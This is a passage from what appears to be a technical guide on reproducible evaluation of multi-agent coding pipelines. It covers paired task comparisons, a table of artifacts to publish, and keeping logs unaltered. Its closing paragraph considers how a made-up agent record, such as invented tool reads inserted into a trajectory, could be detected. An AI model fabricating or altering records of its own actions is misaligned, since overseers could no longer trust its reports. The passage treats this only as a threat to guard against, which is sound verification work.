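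Testing both agents on the same tasks helps because some tasks are harder than others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one setup led by 0.054 on average. Its lead of 0.300 on a single task added 0.060 to that average, so without that task the other setup would have been slightly ahead. The tests then ran three more times. The analysis averaged the repeats for each task, which gave five pairs of scores to compare. Treating the 15 repeats as separate tasks would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. More repeats give a better estimate for those five tasks, but finding out whether the result holds on other tasks requires testing more of them.

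### What to publish with a pipeline

A team that publishes a multi-agent pipeline should release enough for others both to replay its runs and to perform new ones:

| Material | For replay | For reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Task, starting files, code and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, tool definitions and stopping rules | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance conditions and checkers | Yes | Yes |
| Every model and tool request, with its result and position | Yes | For comparison |
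| Clock readings and random-number states | Yes | Seeds only |
| Rule for requests that don't match the record | Yes | No |
| Exact model version, or the model's weights | For identification | Yes |
| A way to reset databases and other outside systems | If part of the run is live | Yes |
| Results of every attempt, including failed and unfinished ones | No | Yes |

The recorded settings should be the ones the software actually sent. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent a temperature. A model's name may also not identify the exact version. Luan and colleagues recorded the name "deepseek-v4-flash" but couldn't confirm which version the server had used, so someone who repeats the study may get a different model.

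The team should also keep the original records unchanged. Khatchadourian's software rewrote the logs of cases in which decisions had varied and left out the tool results, so nobody could check afterwards whether those results supported the agents' answers. These were the cases most worth investigating. If the team has to remove private data, it should confirm that the edited record still replays.

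The essay *reproducible agent trajectory* compares a reproducible run to a reproducible software build, in which anyone can compile the public source code and confirm that it produces the distributed program. It argues that a reproducible run would let outsiders detect a made-up record. Replaying saved outputs is not enough, because if someone invented A's reads of the last three invoices and added them to the record, the replay could return those reads without any mismatch. An outsider could instead regenerate the model's outputs from published weights on a server with repeatable arithmetic, and compare the tool results with the original invoices. For a model that only its provider can run, the best available evidence is a record whose hash someone outside the team received during the run.
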